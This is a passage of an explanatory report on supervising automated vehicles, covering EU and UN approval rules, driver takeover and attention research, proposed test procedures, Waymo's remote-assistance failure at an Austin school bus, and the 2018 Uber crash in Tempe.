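Some products have reached European roads through an exemption instead. Under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, a national authority can provisionally approve new technology that does not meet existing rules if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe as technology that does. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, Ford has an Article 39 approval for hands-off motorway driving with its BlueCruise system.

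On 10 April 2026, RDW approved a more capable system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, the system also overtakes on two-way roads and relies primarily on the driver to manage risk by monitoring and intervening.

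Other governments pressed Tesla to change the system. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that by December it warned inattentive drivers earlier and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla had also reduced how far above the speed limit a driver could set the car, from 50% to 10%. Twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval.

EU-wide approval needs support from at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that a committee might vote on 15 December and that France would vote in favour. A rejection would end the national approvals after six months, according to Jakobi.

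### The takeover request in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the ADS to check that the fallback user could respond to a takeover request. The ADS must detect at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls. If it doesn't, it must warn the user, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. It must also request one if the user leaves the seat or unfastens the belt.

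The request must escalate within four seconds. If the person still doesn't take over, the ADS keeps driving until at least ten seconds after the request started, then begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre can begin sooner only if there is a severe failure. It slows the car to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while it brakes, 524 metres in all. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, the ADS must send the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For a sudden event, the ADS sends the request as soon as it detects the problem and must do any emergency braking itself.

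A ten-second takeover time may not suit a level 3 system on other roads. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, UN Regulation 185 does not set fixed performance figures. A manufacturer that uses the regulation should therefore expect to justify its own takeover time with tests.

### How long drivers take and what they miss

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to take over at 70 mph when the car asked them to. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Nothing dangerous was happening, so the slowest drivers may have taken their time. Even so, a rule based on the median would give some people too little time, so a pass criterion should cover the slow end of the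 range.

Britain's Department for Transport has examined planned takeovers with a larger sample. IOTA, a British transport body, describes a project in which 97 people, chosen to represent UK drivers, used simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. They met motorway roadworks and congestion, which both exceeded the limits of automated lane keeping and led to a takeover request. IOTA links the project to the department's concern about the ten-second rule.

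A takeover test should record lane position, braking, mirror checks and the distance to other vehicles, as well as how long the driver takes to grab the wheel, because a driver may grab it in three seconds and then swerve into an occupied lane without checking the mirror.

The best-known experiment on supervision is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), led by researchers at Volvo Cars. For about 30 minutes on a test track, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

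These drivers had seen the object but had not understood in time that they needed to act. In the technical specification ISO/TS 5283-1, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles*, a driver's readiness consists of being available, being engaged in the driving task and intending to intervene. At the school bus, a gaze camera can show that the driver is looking ahead, but not whether the driver has noticed the flashing lights, or has noticed them and expects the car to brake.

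Hands-off driving adds a physical delay when the driver takes over. Traficom notes that the driver first has to move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning, while still watching the traffic. Some Tesla models have an unusually shaped wheel, which may be harder to grip. Tests in a simulator with an ordinary fixed wheel would not reveal either problem.

Drivers' attention also changes over weeks, which a half-hour experiment cannot capture. Reagan and colleagues (2021) gave 20 people cars with driver assistance for a month (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). Those whose car combined lane centring with speed control were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a test using only drivers new to the system could underestimate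 disengagement.

### Does better assistance make worse supervisors?

ETSC argues that drivers naturally pay less attention as systems become more capable, and cannot then be expected to intervene in a split second. UNECE partly agrees, since it also expects supervision to weaken as systems improve.

Tesla markets its system on its safety benefits, and Traficom, the Finnish agency, found that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. In its reply to critics, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW attributes the system's safety to continuous, strict monitoring of the driver, which in its view makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance.

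Both sides could be right about attention and still disagree about crashes. The number of errors that nobody corrects is the number of system errors multiplied by the share that the driver misses:

uncorrected errors = system errors × share missed

Suppose a basic system makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 km and its driver misses 5% of them, leaving 0.5 uncorrected errors. A better system makes only one error over the same distance, but its driver trusts it more and misses half of its errors, which also leaves 0.5. The driver of the better system supervises much less well, but the risk is the same. If that driver missed only a quarter of the errors, the risk would be lower. Settling the dispute therefore requires measuring both how often the system makes dangerous errors and how often drivers miss them.

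RDW has published more evidence than most authorities. It carried out over 1,000 test runs in more than 3,000 hours, used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system, and checked Tesla's statistical analysis. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is only about 600 km per car, so many drivers were probably still new to the system. RDW does not define a relevant incident, and a count of incidents does not measure how often drivers failed to notice an error that caused no harm.

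Critics have evidence from crashes and from comparisons of crash rates. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* reports that Ford's BlueCruise was the system involved in the two fatal US crashes that NTSB blamed on overreliance. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian report, cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. The institute sees clear benefits from automatic emergency braking, but no significant reduction in crashes from adding lane centring to adaptive cruise control. This counts against broad safety claims for level 2, but it mostly concerns systems simpler than Tesla's.

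The experiments give good reason to believe that reliable assistance weakens drivers' supervision. It is still unresolved whether more capable systems make up for this by causing fewer errors. Public evidence on how often ordinary owners miss those errors would help most. Until that evidence exists, a manufacturer that names the driver as its main safeguard should have to test the driver and the system together.

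### A test procedure

Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers, gives a car full credit for its motorway assistance only if the car also keeps the driver sufficiently engaged. The procedure below applies the same principle to the school bus. Testers can use a simulator or a closed track with a soft dummy bus, and should never run the failure tests on a public road.

The testers first establish what the driver was really doing. They record the driver with their own cameras, and then trained reviewers who cannot see the system's warnings label each period as engaged or disengaged. These labels let the testers check the monitoring system against evidence that doesn't come from the system.

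They then test three kinds of supervising driver:

- Distracted drivers type on a phone, look down repeatedly (as Uber's safety driver did before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona) or alternate long glances away with very short glances at the road. Others do mental arithmetic while looking ahead. The camera will probably miss the arithmetic, so the test is whether these drivers still brake for the bus.
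- Drowsy drivers take part after a night of restricted sleep, in a simulator or with a second person at dual controls. They rate their sleepiness every five minutes. UN Regulation 182, a new rule on drowsiness warnings that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted in March 2026, covers detecting fatigue and warning the driver, but a warning does not make a tired person fit to supervise.
- Wrongly confident drivers have used the system for at least a month. After 30 minutes of faultless assistance, the car approaches a bus with flashing lights and does not slow down. Afterwards the testers ask each driver what they expected the car to do. A comparable group meets the same bus while driving manually.

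For a level 3 system, a separate group of fallback users reads, watches films or rests before a takeover request at motorway roadworks. Some receive the request when there are obstacles in the next lane, so that testers can see whether they check before steering. In other runs, the participant ignores the request so that testers can confirm that the car stops by itself.

The testers measure both missed and false alarms, because a more sensitive monitor usually reduces the first and increases the second. Suppose a monitor judges the driver every 10 seconds. The driver is disengaged in 1% of these periods, and the monitor detects 95% of them but also warns in 2% of the engaged periods. Over 1,000 periods, it gives about 9.5 correct warnings and 19.8 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false. The driver would hear about seven false warnings an hour, and many drivers would learn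 to silence the warnings without thinking.

The limits in this table are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own in the safety case.

| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Eyes on a phone | A warning within 5 seconds in at least 95% of trials, and within 8 seconds in all of them |
| Repeated short glances | A warning before the driver has spent 10 of any 15 seconds looking away |
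| Drowsy driver | A warning in at least 90% of the periods that reviewers label as severe drowsiness; the system becomes unavailable if the signs continue |
| Attentive driver | No more than one false warning an hour, including drivers with glasses, sunglasses or hats |
| Silent failure at the bus | All 60 experienced users stop before the bus, and they brake no later on average than the manual group |
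| Takeover at roadworks | At least 95% of users have stable control before the car begins to stop itself, and none leaves the lane without checking |
| No response to the request | The car stops safely in every trial |

Even if all 60 drivers stop, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5% at the 95% confidence level. That would be too high for a manoeuvre that can kill a child, so this test can only be used to reject bad designs.

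The testers should also separate drivers who failed while looking away from those who failed while looking at the bus. Better driver monitoring may help the first group. For the second, the manufacturer has to change what the car does, for example by having it stop for every bus with flashing lights or by switching off the assistance on roads where school buses stop.

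## Checking that remote assistants give the right answer in time

A driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to notice that it is about to pass a school bus. If the ADS cannot interpret the scene, a remote assistant has to check it. The assistant sees the street only through the car's cameras, often for a few seconds, before switching to another car.

A tester must check how often the assistant's answer is right and whether it still matches the situation on the street when it reaches the car. When the question is whether to pass a school bus, accuracy matters more than speed. If the car has to wait for an answer, a slow one only prolongs the wait, but a wrong "pass" sends the car past children.

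### From the request to the vehicle's decision

Waymo's reply to Senator Markey gives the fullest public account of how remote-assistance requests are handled. When the ADS meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software assigns to a free assistant certified for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistant looks at the scene and enters an answer, which the ADS uses or rejects, then returns to a pool that serves the whole fleet. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", and the ADS stays in control of the car throughout.

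Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | What can fail | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS sends a request | It has high confidence in a wrong reading and sends nothing, or it sends an unclear question | Share of staged bus encounters that produce a request |
| Software finds an assistant | Nobody qualified is free, or the assistant does not know the state's school-bus law | Longest waits, and test results on local law |
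| The network carries the video | The picture freezes, arrives late or leaves out a stop arm | Age and completeness of the picture on the assistant's screen |
| The assistant reviews it | The assistant misreads the scene, copies what other drivers do or presses the wrong button | Share of wrong answers on scenes where the truth is known |
| The network carries the answer | The scene has changed by the time the answer arrives | Age of the answer when the car moves |
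| The ADS uses or rejects it | It accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one | Share of deliberately wrong answers that it rejects |

A missing request is the hardest failure to find because it leaves no human answer to review. Testers have to search the driving data for every encounter with a school bus and check whether the car sent a request.

Waymo's assistants do not watch a car before it sends a request, so they start without knowing what happened a few seconds earlier. A driver who had pulled up behind the bus would have seen its lights come on, but the assistant knows this only if the screen shows it.

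### What happened in Austin on 12 January 2026

In the January incident, something in this sequence went wrong. According to NTSB's preliminary account, the school bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

The Waymo car, coming the other way in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Novi, Michigan. A fourth car drove by in the right eastbound lane before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

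NTSB has not reported what the assistant saw, how old the picture was, how long the assistant took to answer, or whether the "No" was a misreading or a slip. It also has not reported whether the ADS had itself detected the lights or the stop arms. By September 2026, NTSB had published no probable cause, so it is too early to attribute the incident to human error alone.

Some press reports go further than the evidence. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing cars prompted the request, but NTSB gives only the order of events. This matters to engineers because if other drivers' behaviour lowered the ADS's confidence in a correct reading of the bus, the fault began before the assistant saw anything.

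The software defect behind Waymo's December recall doesn't explain the "No" either. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was in how the ADS judged whether the car was blocking the bus, and it could make the car proceed without an answer from a remote assistant.

NTSB is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, but has not said whether an assistant was involved. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the NTSB inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. NHTSA is separately examining, through a recall query, whether the December remedy worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents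 under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, while Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Three weeks after the incident, Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles. He asked what their remote staff may do, where they work, what licences they hold, how long signals take and how often vehicles need help. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines those findings with the companies' replies.

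| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | Where they work | Driver's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania | US |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan | US |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada | US, except a few staff with disabilities |
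| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | US | US |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive slowly | Not disclosed | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | Advise and suggest paths; prompt a slow move off a fast road (unused as of February 2026) | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine |
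| Zoox | Advise and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst | US | US |

The delays are hard to compare because some companies gave averages and others gave the worst case. Half of transmissions also take longer than the median, which doesn't show how much longer. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

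When a car is stopped at a school bus, network delay accounts for little of the risk. A network round trip to the Philippines takes about 0.2 seconds longer than one to Michigan. A walking child covers about 28 centimetres in that time, compared with about 7 metres during a five-second review. Shortening the review or checking the path again before the car moves would reduce the risk far more than relocating the remote centre.

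Distance may still matter for security and jurisdiction, and a faster connection would not resolve those concerns. Markey argued that foreign centres could be easier for hostile actors to take over and might fall outside US data-protection rules. He also noted that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States.

Licences are a more serious concern in the school-bus case, because the right answer depends on local law. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and checks their English, and that they do not handle its most complex tasks. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence cannot replace a US one. But a US licence is also weak evidence, because someone who passed a driving test in Michigan may not know when Texas requires oncoming traffic to stop. Testing every assistant who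 may answer this question on Texas school-bus law would provide better evidence than either licence.

Markey's office also said that the assistant in the January incident might have had no US licence or might have received outdated information over a slow connection. NTSB has not ruled out either possibility. The assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is shorter than in the Philippines, so both are less likely than they would be for an assistant there.

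### How often vehicles need help

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need human help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the rate of requests per mile had fallen materially, but gave no number. May Mobility said companies measure requests differently, so a comparison could mislead.

Motional came closest to giving a figure. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The mix of requests changed, but the total could have risen or fallen.

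Staffing figures are not enough to work out how often cars need help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If they spent half of that time on requests and each request took 10 seconds, they could answer about 2.1 million requests a week, or roughly five per ride. The real number may be far lower, since some of the 70 deal with collisions and other longer events. The same staffing could therefore support cars that rarely need help or cars that need it several times on every trip.

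Any disclosure rule would have to define which events companies must count. Markey's letter cites a 2021 report in which a former Waymo operator said he intervened about 30 times a day, whereas Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. These figures may well cover different events. A useful report would separate requests sent, answers given before the ADS had resolved the situation itself, and answers that changed what the vehicle did, because only the last group shows how much the driving depends on people.

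Markey also asked about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo treated the information as confidential in its reply of 17 February. Two weeks later, the NTSB published its account of the January exchange.

### Can the vehicle reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies say that their ADS will not follow dangerous advice. Zoox makes the strongest claim, telling Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant's view is out of date. Waymo says that its ADS can reject suggestions and that it tests this in every software release. Markey's office replies that the January incident casts doubt on such assurances, because the car did what the assistant's wrong answer permitted.

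Whether the assurance holds depends on what kind of answer the assistant gives. If the assistant suggests a path, the ADS can check it with its own sensors. A video published by Waymo shows a car delaying a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The assistant's mistake or delay does no harm there, because the car can detect the cyclist independently.

If the ADS cannot tell whether a school bus's signals are active and asks a remote assistant, it has no better evidence for checking the answer. It can confirm that the path beside the bus is clear, as it may have been the whole time in Austin, but a clear path doesn't make passing legal, and a child may still step out from behind the bus.

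A short calculation shows how much weight a single answer can carry. Let p be the chance that the signals are active, as the ADS estimates it before the answer arrives. Let m be the share of active signals that assistants wrongly report as off, and c the share of inactive signals that they correctly report as off. After the answer "signals off", the chance that they are active is

p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × c)

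Suppose assistants are right 99% of the time in both cases, so that m is 0.01 and c is 0.99. If the ADS initially put the chance of active signals at 50%, the answer lowers it to 1%. If the ADS started at 99%, the answer lowers the chance to 50%. An ADS that combines evidence in this way can abandon a correct detection that was nearly certain. It will reliably reject the answer only if its designers make its own detection of an active signal override the assistant's answer.

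One answer from an assistant who is right 99% of the time isn't enough to justify passing the school bus, because even a 1% chance of error is far above the earlier threshold of about 1 in 10,000.

NTSB's account fits at least three explanations of what the ADS did in January, each calling for a different fix. The ADS may have been uncertain and relied on the assistant's answer, in which case answers need to be more accurate. It may have detected the signals but followed the answer anyway, in which case it needs to be able to veto answers. Or it may already have been likely to pass, since Waymo says its cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, in which case it needs better detection. The incident shows that a wrong answer can reach a Waymo car without any later check stopping the pass.

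The companies mainly reply that the ADS remains in charge, and Waymo says its own cars usually resolve their questions before an assistant responds. This limits how many answers can do harm, but it doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. They may even be less accurate than average, because the ADS tends to resolve the easy questions itself.

Invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose a fleet receives 10,000 safety-relevant answers a week, 0.1% of them are wrong and the ADS rejects half of the wrong ones:

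10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 wrong actions a week

Five wrong actions a week add up to about 260 a year, even with assistants who are right 99.9% of the time. If the ADS had settled nine out of ten requests by itself, the company could truthfully report five wrong actions in 100,000 requests, or 0.005%, although there would still be five on the road each week.

The half that the ADS rejects may also not include the wrong answers that matter here. If five of the ten wrong answers are bad paths and five are false statements about signals, the ADS might reject every bad path and accept every false statement. The rejection rate would then be 50% on average but zero at school buses. A company that quotes a rejection rate should therefore give it separately for each type of question.

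### Comparing the remedies

To compare remedies, suppose that two of the ten wrong answers in the example come from unclear questions, three from old or incomplete video, and five from assistants who misread a good picture or press the wrong button. The ADS again rejects half of the wrong answers that remain, except in the last row.

| Remedy | Wrong answers a week | Wrong actions a week | Main cost |
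|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 5 | |
| Clearer questions and answers | 8 | 4 | Redesign and retraining |
| Fresh video with a replay | 7 | 3.5 | More data and a longer review |
| A second reader for every answer | About 5 | About 2.5 | More staff time and a slower answer |
| A veto when the ADS detects an active signal | 10 | 1, if it blocks nine in ten | Cars stuck behind buses with faulty signals |

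A second reader greatly reduces the risk if the two readers make their mistakes independently. In the calculation above, if two readers who are each right 99% of the time both answer "signals off", the chance that the signals are active falls from 50% to about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly where passing becomes acceptable. But both readers see the same video. If one in ten of their mistakes comes from a picture that would mislead anyone, the chance falls only to about 1 in 900. The second reader should at least not see the first reader's answer, and ideally should have a different camera view.

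Having a second reader check all 10,000 answers at five seconds each would take about 14 hours a week, a tiny fraction of the hours that Waymo's assistants are on duty. The added delay is a bigger obstacle than the staff time. It is acceptable when a car is waiting at a bus but less so when it is blocking a junction, so a company could reserve the second reader for actions where an error can kill and waiting is safe.

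Making a prompt clearer takes little work, and the combined question in the January prompt is an obvious one to reword. The developer can test the change by showing the same recorded scenes to two groups of assistants, one with the old prompt and one with the new. Fresh video helps only if the assistant has to use it, so the software could disable the "pass" answers until the assistant has watched the replay, or whenever the picture is more than a second old.

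The veto is the best place to start, because it works even when the assistant, the wording and the video all fail. It would have stopped the car in Austin if the ADS had detected the lights or the stop arms. Otherwise, the car would still have depended on the assistant, so a veto has to work together with the cautious default described earlier.

### Testing the assistants

Companies already train and check their remote staff. Waymo's assistants pass a certification test for each type of request, practise on recordings of real events and recertify every six months. They also take tests for colour blindness, which matters for questions about red lights. Motional's training lasts about 60 days. May Mobility's managers watch assistants at work and turn poorly handled sessions into simulations for training.

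Working hours vary widely. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while those at May Mobility work just under seven hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of the companies published error rates by hour of the shift, so we can't tell which arrangement is safer. A tester should ask for those rates, because average accuracy over a shift can hide a decline towards the end.

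Incentives can also affect the answers. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, which is sensible for a question about a dirty seat but could encourage assistants to rush a question about a school bus. It also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake. This takes a careless assistant off the task, but it could discourage assistants from reporting errors nobody else has noticed. Interiano says that Aurora protects staff who report fatigue or safety concerns from retaliation.

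Waymo's best independent evidence is a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at a remote assistance centre. The auditors checked training, procedures and whether the work counted as assistance rather than driving. They found that Waymo's practices followed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's industry guide to remote assistance. Waymo's summary of the audit doesn't include a measured rate of wrong answers, and the audit took place before the January incident.

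A direct test would mix recorded scenes into the assistants' normal work without telling them which requests are real. The testers would already know the correct answers. The scenes should include:

- a bus with active signals while other cars drive past it, as in Austin;
- a bus on the far side of a turn lane, where Texas law still requires the car to wait;
- low sun on the lights, or a lorry in front of the stop arm;
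- a broken-down bus with its signals off;
- a city bus that looks like a school bus;
- a frozen or delayed picture, for which the right answer is "cannot tell".

Active signals should appear often enough to keep assistants alert. If the ADS waits without asking whenever it detects a signal, most requests to assistants will be about buses with their signals off. They could get used to answering "pass" and miss the rare active signal. Testers should report wrong "pass" answers separately from needless waits. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of answers are wrong takes about 3,000 scenes without a mistake.

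The vehicle needs a separate test on a closed track. A tester parks a dummy bus with its lights flashing, waits for the car to send its request and deliberately gives the wrong answer, "signals off". The car should stay where it is. The tester then repeats the run with the lights partly covered, to find how much can be covered before the ADS stops detecting them and begins to depend on the assistant.

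EU Regulation 2022/1426 supports part of this programme. Its definition of operational safety leaves out remote operators, but its annex on compliance assessment covers them. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the relevant passages. The manufacturer's safety analysis must address lost connections and a remote operator's mistakes and misunderstandings. The approval authority must also check critical scenarios, such as the absence of the remote operator. The text does not mention an operator who is present but wrong. However, the authority can add scenarios, so it could require the dummy-bus test.

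In May 2026, the working group that drafted the new UN rules listed remote assistance among the matters that the original versions do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until the group addresses it, a manufacturer has to set its own limits for wrong and late answers and justify them in the safety case.

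## Dividing the oversight duty between manufacturer, suppliers and operators

A manufacturer that sets limits for wrong and late answers usually depends on other companies to meet them. One company may make the camera software that recognises a school bus, another may make the ADS that decides when to ask for help, and a third may employ the people who answer. Even if each company meets its own specification, the car can still drive past children at a school bus.

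### How every part can pass and the whole can fail

Suppose a perception supplier makes the software that turns camera images into a list of objects, and promises that the software will read a school bus's signals correctly in 99% of encounters. For each bus, the software outputs one label, "signals active" or "signals off", with no measure of doubt. The ADS developer is the integrator, the company that combines the parts into a working system. It has set the ADS to send the remote centre a request whenever a reading is doubtful. The remote centre has promised to answer 95% of requests within ten seconds.

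Low sun then washes out a bus's red lights, and the software outputs "signals off". The ADS has received no indication of uncertainty, so it sends no request to the remote centre, and nobody there sees the bus. The supplier is still within its 1% allowance, the ADS has applied its threshold correctly, and the centre has answered every request it received.

If the fleet meets 10,000 buses with active signals in a year, the software misreads 100 of them. If it marked 90 of those readings as doubtful, assistants who are right 99% of the time would correct about 89, leaving 11 wrong passes. Without the marks, all 100 misreadings lead to wrong passes. The supplier's accuracy and the centre's response time are the same in both cases.

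A confidence score solves this only if both companies agree on what it means. The integrator needs to know whether outputs scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, and whether that still holds at dusk or in rain. Neural networks often give scores that are too high, especially in unfamiliar scenes, so a threshold of 0.9 may let through far more errors than the integrator expects.

The seven-field requirement for the school bus depends less on these scores, because it triggers a request for any vehicle that may be a school bus. But the perception software still has to report that the yellow shape behind a lorry may be a school bus. The remote centre also needs a forecast of these requests from the ADS developer before it plans its shifts.

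Some developers are removing the boundary between perception and planning by using end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 paper in which Japan raises concerns about these systems, including limited visibility into the model's decisions and difficulty finding root causes after an accident. Such a model may have no separate output for "possible school bus", so the developer has to build and test one if a human is to approve passing the bus.

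### Interface agreements and parts built for an unknown car

When a customer and a supplier share safety work, ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement. Each company names a safety manager, and the two agree on which safety activities each will carry out, which documents they will exchange and who will review them. The supplier must also report problems that could prevent it from meeting the agreed safety requirements.

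Such an agreement can be complete under ISO 26262 and still not cover the case of the school bus in low sun, because that standard deals with faults and the camera had none. The companies therefore need to extend the agreement to errors that occur without a fault, which ISO 21448 covers, and to the people who are supposed to catch them.

Suppliers often begin developing a part before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier records its assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements the part will have to meet, then develops the part accordingly. The integrator later checks each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference does no harm.

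Suppliers have good commercial reasons to work like this. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, welcomes the new UN rules partly because they let suppliers support different vehicle architectures without being tied to one technical solution. But the more kinds of vehicle a camera goes into, the more its safety depends on assumptions made before anyone had chosen the vehicle.

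Assumptions about people are easy to leave out because they seem obvious to whoever makes them. A supplier that designed its software for level 2 cars may have accepted missing some school bus stop arms in return for fewer false alarms, expecting a driver to be watching the road. If a robotaxi developer buys the same software, there will be no driver to notice the stop arms it misses. The table gives examples of what each document should state.

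| Question about the human | Interface agreement for a known robotaxi | Assumption for a camera built for an unknown car |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone watching? | Nobody watches until the ADS sends a request | A driver watches the road at all times |
| What can the person see? | Live video and a 10-second replay from the car's cameras | The road itself, independently of this camera |
| How long does the person have? | The car waits; a second assistant gets the request after 30 seconds | The driver can correct an error within 2 seconds |
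| What does the person know? | Texas school-bus law and this type of request | How to drive, but not how the software works |
| What if the person does nothing? | The car stays stopped | The vehicle has another safeguard, which the integrator must supply |

The second row needs the closest check. A driver can see a stop arm that glare hides from the camera, but a remote assistant looking through that camera may miss it too. An integrator that replaces the driver with a remote assistant therefore loses an independent view of the road as well as a quick reaction.

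### The Tempe crash

A car that combined two companies' systems killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own experimental ADS to a Volvo XC90, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The full investigation is in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

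The Volvo came with a factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two companies gave NTSB two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not choose between competing commands. Switching off Volvo's system avoided both conflicts, but Uber did not replace all of that system's functions.

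Uber's ADS also deliberately delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the ADS checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the ADS braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

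The recorded data show how little time this left:

| Time before impact | Speed | What the ADS did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no conflict | Looked down |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looked down |
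| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Recognised the emergency and began the one-second delay | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Disengaged | Took hold of the steering |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

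NTSB's findings support reading the crash as an interface failure, although NTSB did not describe it that way. Volvo's braking was off because the two systems could not share the radar frequencies or the brakes, and Uber's braking was limited because Uber expected its operator to intervene. Both decisions relied on the operator, whom nobody was monitoring in real time.

Other gaps were within Uber. Its trainers taught operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told NTSB that they saw them routinely, but the software designers had not accounted for such pedestrians. Whenever the ADS changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

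In late 2017, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record events during a drive, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. The cars already depended on a human for emergency braking, and the change left only one person to notice a hazard. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

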